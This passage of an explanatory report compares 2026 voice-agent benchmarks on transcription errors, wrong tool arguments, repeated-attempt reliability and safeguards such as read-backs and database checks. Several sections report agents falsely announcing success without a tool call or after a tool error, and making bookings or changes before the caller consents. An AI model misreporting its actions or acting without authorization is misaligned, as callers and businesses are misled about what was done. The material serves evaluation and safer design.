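*EVA-Bench* grades voice agents using similar categories: made-up tool arguments, misrepresented tool results and other claims with no source. An argument doesn't count as made up if the agent could have gotten it from the caller's words, an earlier result, the company's rules or simple arithmetic.

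Other errors can do Marlowe just as much harm without being inventions:

| What goes wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| The agent books the tour for "Barlow" | Mishearing |
| Marlowe says "four, no, five", and the agent books four | A missed correction |
| The agent books the tour before Marlowe accepts the price | An unauthorized action |
| The agent's text says 2:30, but its voice says 2:13 | An error in speaking |
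| The agent multiplies £8 by four and gets £36 | A reasoning error |

The categories can overlap. If the agent hears only the end of "Marlowe" and makes up the rest, the wrong name is partly misheard and partly invented.

### How often agents fail, and why

In March 2026, *τ-Voice* tested live voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks involving shops, airlines and phone companies. An AI system played the caller in synthetic voices. After each call, software compared the company's database with the correct final state. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks in clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% in text.

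Two people then examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models or most of the voice agents had completed under easier conditions. They attributed 14 of the failures to the simulated caller and the other 77 to the agent.

| Agent's error | Failed calls |
|---|---|
| Logical | 29 |
| Transcription | 26 |
| Hallucination | 12 |
| Unresponsive, or misjudged when someone was speaking | 5 |
| Ran out of time | 5 |

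Hallucinations therefore caused about 13% of the 91 failures. In one of these calls, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. Agents may have invented details more often than this, because the raters looked for the first critical error in each call. If an agent misheard a name and later announced a success that never happened, the call would probably count as a transcription error.

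Identifying the caller was the biggest obstacle. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, and then couldn't continue.

Later agents have scored higher. besthub.dev's *First End-to-End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports *τ-Voice* results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in tests that included accents, noise and lost audio. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 completed 52.1% of the tasks, GPT-Realtime-2 39.8% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 37.7%. The article wrongly credits Artificial Analysis with creating the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

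In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra as its backend at medium reasoning effort, ranked first on Tau3, a newer benchmark that covers the same three industries. The ranking doesn't show how many calls still fail. OpenAI also suggests the lighter GPT-6 Luna for routine work such as scheduling, so a museum that follows this advice can't assume its agent would do as well as one that uses Astra.

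### The right tool with the wrong value

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems in April 2026 on 100 requests recorded by 12 people, who paused, hesitated and corrected themselves as they would on a real call. GPT-Realtime did best. It scored 0.876 for choosing tools, a measure that falls when an agent skips a tool it needs or calls one it doesn't, but only 0.680 for the accuracy of its arguments. It got every tool and every argument right in 60 of the 100 tasks.

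These argument scores don't separate inventions from other errors. If a caller asks for a flight to New York and then changes it to Boston, an agent that books New York has made an error but hasn't invented anything, because the caller did say New York. GPT-Realtime completed 59% of the tasks with this kind of correction, and a cascade built around GPT-4o completed 18%.

Voice agents can pass wrong arguments to tools even when they haven't misheard the caller. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models of the kind companies use in cascades, giving them the caller's words as text. Only 53 of the 490 scenarios contained text that was garbled or split across messages. Six of the models earned 65% to 78% of the available points for argument values, compared with 82% to 89% for choosing the right operation.

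Speech makes the problem worse. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares speech and text on the same tasks, using Qwen3-Omni, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows how often each failure occurred.

| Failure | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, number or other value taken from the caller | 32% | 2% |
| Tool error | 42% | 26% |
| Repeating the same failed call | 29% | 18% |

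Mishearing could explain the rise in tool errors from 26% in text to 42% in speech, but not most of the errors in text. The model also tended to make changes without permission when a caller insisted, though the researchers didn't measure how much more often this happened in speech.

A misheard value can lead to an invented detail. Mishra and colleagues describe a call to a courier company in which speech recognition gets one digit of a tracking number wrong. The model chooses the right tool for changing the delivery date, but calls it with the wrong number and before the caller has agreed to the new date. The tool returns an error, and the model then tells the caller that everything is confirmed, which is the only invented detail among these errors.

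### Claims that run ahead of the tool

Agents often talk while a tool is working to avoid silence. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, the open system Ultravox started speaking an average of 3.9 seconds after the caller finished but didn't call its first tool until 6.0 seconds. It began 88% of its replies with a filler such as "Let me check on that." This filler isn't an invention, because it makes no claim about the result. The agent would be inventing a detail if it said "Yes, there are places at two" before the tool returned a result.

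An agent that stays silent while it calls a tool can't make a premature claim, but the caller may think the line has dropped. In *MTVA-Bench*, GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls silently.

False claims of success are easier to check, because the tool's response is in the log. When Mishra and colleagues planted a made-up success in a test call, their AI judge marked the claim as unsupported. When the agent correctly reported that a tool had failed, the judge didn't lower the score for supported claims. The researchers also reviewed 12 other rule violations that the judge had flagged and agreed with all of them. In one, the agent claimed to have saved a record, but no tool result supported this. Twelve cases are too few to show how accurate the judge is.

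### Random and persistent failures

A success rate of 90% can describe two very different agents. One might fail on any task one time in ten. Another might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. To tell them apart, developers can compare pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) with pass^k (all k succeed). If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

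pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The table compares three agents over eight attempts at each task.

| How the agent performs | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, and the rest never do | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% of tasks always succeed, and the rest succeed half the time | 90% | 99.9% | 80% |

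The first agent has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding on all eight attempts. A pass@k much higher than pass^k therefore suggests that failures are random, while equal scores below 100% suggest that they are persistent.

Invented details can cause either random or consistent failures. An agent that makes up a tour time on one call in ten fails at random. If the instructions mention "the early tour" without a time, and the agent always tells callers it starts at 10:00 when it actually starts at 9:30, the agent fails every time.

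*EVA-Bench* ran 12 voice systems five times on each of 213 workplace and airline scenarios in 2026. A call passed on accuracy if the system left the database in the correct state, stayed faithful to the available information and the company's rules, and pronounced the important details correctly. The benchmark estimates pass^5 by taking the share of the five calls that passed in each scenario, raising it to the fifth power, and averaging the results across scenarios.

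| System | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 29.2% | 55.2% | 13.2% |

The GPT-5.4 cascade did better on a single attempt and GPT-Realtime-1.5 did better on all five, but the margins of error overlap. Across the 12 systems, the median gap between the last two columns was 44 points.

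GPT-Realtime-1.5's results fit a mixture of random and persistent failures. If it had the same 46.7% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of five attempts would succeed in about 96% of scenarios, well above the actual 71%. All five would succeed in only 2% (about 9% by *EVA-Bench*'s estimation method), well below the actual 28%. If all its failures were persistent, the at-least-one and all-five rates would both be 46.7%.

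In another benchmark, failures were mostly random. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well live agents collect exact details such as names, codes and dates. GPT-Realtime-2, given detailed instructions for checking what it heard, attempted the same 200 tasks three times in ordinary conditions. It succeeded on 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of them, but completed only 103 tasks all three times. It failed 11 tasks every time and had mixed results on the other 86.

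Sampling in the agent is only one source of the randomness. A simulated caller responds to what the agent says, so a small difference early in a call can change the rest of the conversation. Trying again can fix a random failure, but it's risky if the first attempt changed something. For example, Marlowe could end up with two bookings.

### Looking facts up

A lookup can supply a fact that the model never learned or can't recall. Marlowe's tour time has to come from a lookup, because the museum scheduled the tour after GPT-Live-1's knowledge cutoff. But a lookup won't help if the agent searches for the wrong name, and the agent can still misreport what it finds.

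The systems in *EVA-Bench* all had tools for looking up records, yet 43.5% of their conversations got the lowest rating for faithfulness, which means a clear violation with serious consequences. Breaking a company rule also lowers the rating, so this figure isn't the rate of invention. GPT-Realtime-1.5 broke at least one rule in 69% of its conversations, even though the rules were in the agents' instructions, so having the right information available doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

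To measure how much lookups reduce invented details, a developer would need to run the same agent on the same calls with and without its lookup tools, and count unsupported claims separately from broken rules.

### Reading values back

An agent can catch mishearings by reading a value back to the caller or asking the caller to spell it. If the agent reads back every value it plans to send, the caller can also catch invented arguments. Marlowe, for example, would notice a phone number she had never given.

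Ray and Barres measured the effect with three live models, one of them at two reasoning settings. In each of the 200 main tasks, the agent phones a simulated customer to collect one missing value. A text agent completed all 200. The voice agents' first version of the value was wrong between 42% and 69% of the time, depending on the system.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions. The first suggested that the agent check letter by letter when unsure, but didn't require it. The second set out a fixed procedure: ask for the value, spell it or read it back, correct any errors, get the caller's confirmation and only then save the value. The fixed procedure raised success in ordinary conditions by 15 to 37 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

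The fixed procedure still left many errors. Ray and Barres also measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three of their conditions: ordinary audio, heavy noise, and frequent interruptions. The procedure raised that share from 14–41% to 37–54%.

When agents could decide for themselves whether to check a value, only 24% to 37% of the wrong values they checked ended up right. The agents often repeated the error or invented a replacement instead of using the correction. Among all the values that were wrong at first, 35% ended up right when the agent both read the value back and asked for spelling, compared with 10% when it did neither. Because the agents chose when to check, the difference may not be entirely due to checking.

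The benefit could be smaller with real callers. The simulated callers always spelled correctly and corrected every faulty read-back, but a real caller named Marlowe might say yes to "Barlow" on a bad line. The simulated callers also received the agent's speech as text, so they could not mishear it. In a separate check of the audio, 2% to 4% of the agents' utterances contained a clear speech defect, so a real caller could hear the right name while the agent saves the wrong one, or the reverse.

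Some details need more checking than others. Without the fixed procedure, agents got dates right in all three conditions 60% of the time, people's names 30% and medication names 2%. The museum could accept a short confirmation for the date but ask Marlowe to spell her name.

OpenAI also lets developers use keyword biasing with GPT-Live-1, which makes the model more likely to recognize words on a list. This could help with "Tilbrook" or the names of tours, which the museum knows in advance, but probably not with a new customer's surname.

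### Confirming before a change

A final question, such as "That's five people at 2:30 on Saturday the twelfth, shall I book it?", helps catch missed corrections and prevent unauthorized actions. It gives Marlowe a last chance to notice that the agent has kept her original number.

The timing matters because some agents act before the caller has finished speaking. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Grok made 41.6% of its tool calls early and GPT-Realtime 10.8%. Searching early is usually harmless and saves time, but an agent that books early could reserve four places just before Marlowe says "no, five".

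A confirmation can mislead the caller if the agent says "five" but sends "four" to the booking tool. To prevent this, the developer's software can store the values, give them to the agent to read out, and send the same values to the tool once the caller agrees.

Training can also make agents more careful. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni with a small reward for each successful tool call, a small penalty for each failed one, and a final reward for completing the task. On *τ-Voice*, the share of tasks with a wrong change to the database fell from 23% to 10%, and overall success rose from 24% to 53%. The model also began asking callers to spell names, although the researchers had not rewarded this directly. Training and testing used the same underlying tasks with different conversations, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks. The experiment doesn't show what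 a confirmation question would achieve by itself.

Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that an interrupted agent can stop talking while an action continues in the background. If Marlowe says "wait" after agreeing, the software needs to cancel the booking or tell her that it has already gone through. The survey examined published reports on three voice systems in detail, and none had tested the state of a task after an interruption.

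### Checking the database

The agent can say "You're all booked" whether or not the booking exists, so its statement is weak evidence. The software can check by reading the record from the database. If the record is missing, the software can tell the agent that the booking failed, or pass the call to a member of staff. If the record exists, the software can text the saved details to Marlowe, who may spot an error the agent missed.

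Few researchers test agents this way. Negi and colleagues reviewed 91 evaluations of voice systems and found that only 13 checked the outside database or a log of executed actions.

Checking details during the call can also help. In tasks that required several details, Ray and Barres tried validating each value as soon as the agent collected it and letting the agent try again after an error. Success rose from 64% to 82%, but they tested validation and retries together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The museum can check an existing booking reference this way, but it has no record to check a new customer's name against.

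A voice agent can leave the database correct and still tell the caller something false. Marlowe's record might correctly show 2:30 even though the agent told her two o'clock. In *EVA-Bench*, GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the correct state in 73.9% of calls but passed all the accuracy checks in only 46.7%. In 27.2% of calls, the record was right but the agent had made an unsupported claim, broken a rule or mispronounced something important.

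An agent can also leave the database in the correct final state by making a call in the wrong person's name. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that serve several people at once. The best system completed 65% of the tasks that used tools. The benchmark also has a stricter score that rules out unauthorized calls. To catch these calls, a developer has to check the log of actions as well as the final record.

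### Delegating to a stronger model

Delegation addresses weak reasoning and recall in the voice model, so a stronger backend might prevent logical errors like the 29 found in the *τ-Voice* review. It would not prevent transcription errors like the 26 in the same review unless it detects that a value looks wrong and prompts the user to repeat it.

Extra reasoning doesn't reliably correct what the agent misheard. When Ray and Barres raised GPT-Realtime-2 from its minimal to its highest reasoning setting, success across all three conditions rose from 15% to 20% when the agent chose how to check values, but fell from 45.5% to 38.5% under the fixed procedure. They tested reasoning inside one voice model, so a separate backend could behave differently.

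Delegation also creates a wait during which the voice model may invent something, and the model may misreport the answer when it arrives. For the booking call, a developer can make OpenAI's recommended rule against guessing more specific by telling the agent not to say "booked" until the backend returns a reference number. This instruction makes a false claim less likely but can't rule one out.

The first-place result on Tau3 is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much delegation contributed. At the July launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 also beat ChatGPT's older voice mode on an internal version of the benchmark's phone-company tasks. Like the other launch comparisons, this one doesn't isolate the backend's effect.

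Another delegation system performed less well. Negi and colleagues report that it completed 57.3% of tasks on *EVA-Bench*, compared with 73.9% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, which had no separate backend. However, the simulated caller in that test received the agent's text instead of its speech. Training the system to use tools also made it start talking during more of the caller's pauses (68.2%, up from 53.2%).

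A developer could measure how much the backend affects these errors by running the same booking calls through GPT-Live-1 twice, once with GPT-6 Luna and once with GPT-6 Astra. If Astra reduces wrong prices and false confirmations but "Marlowe" still becomes "Barlow" just as often, the museum needs both a stronger backend and a better way to check names.
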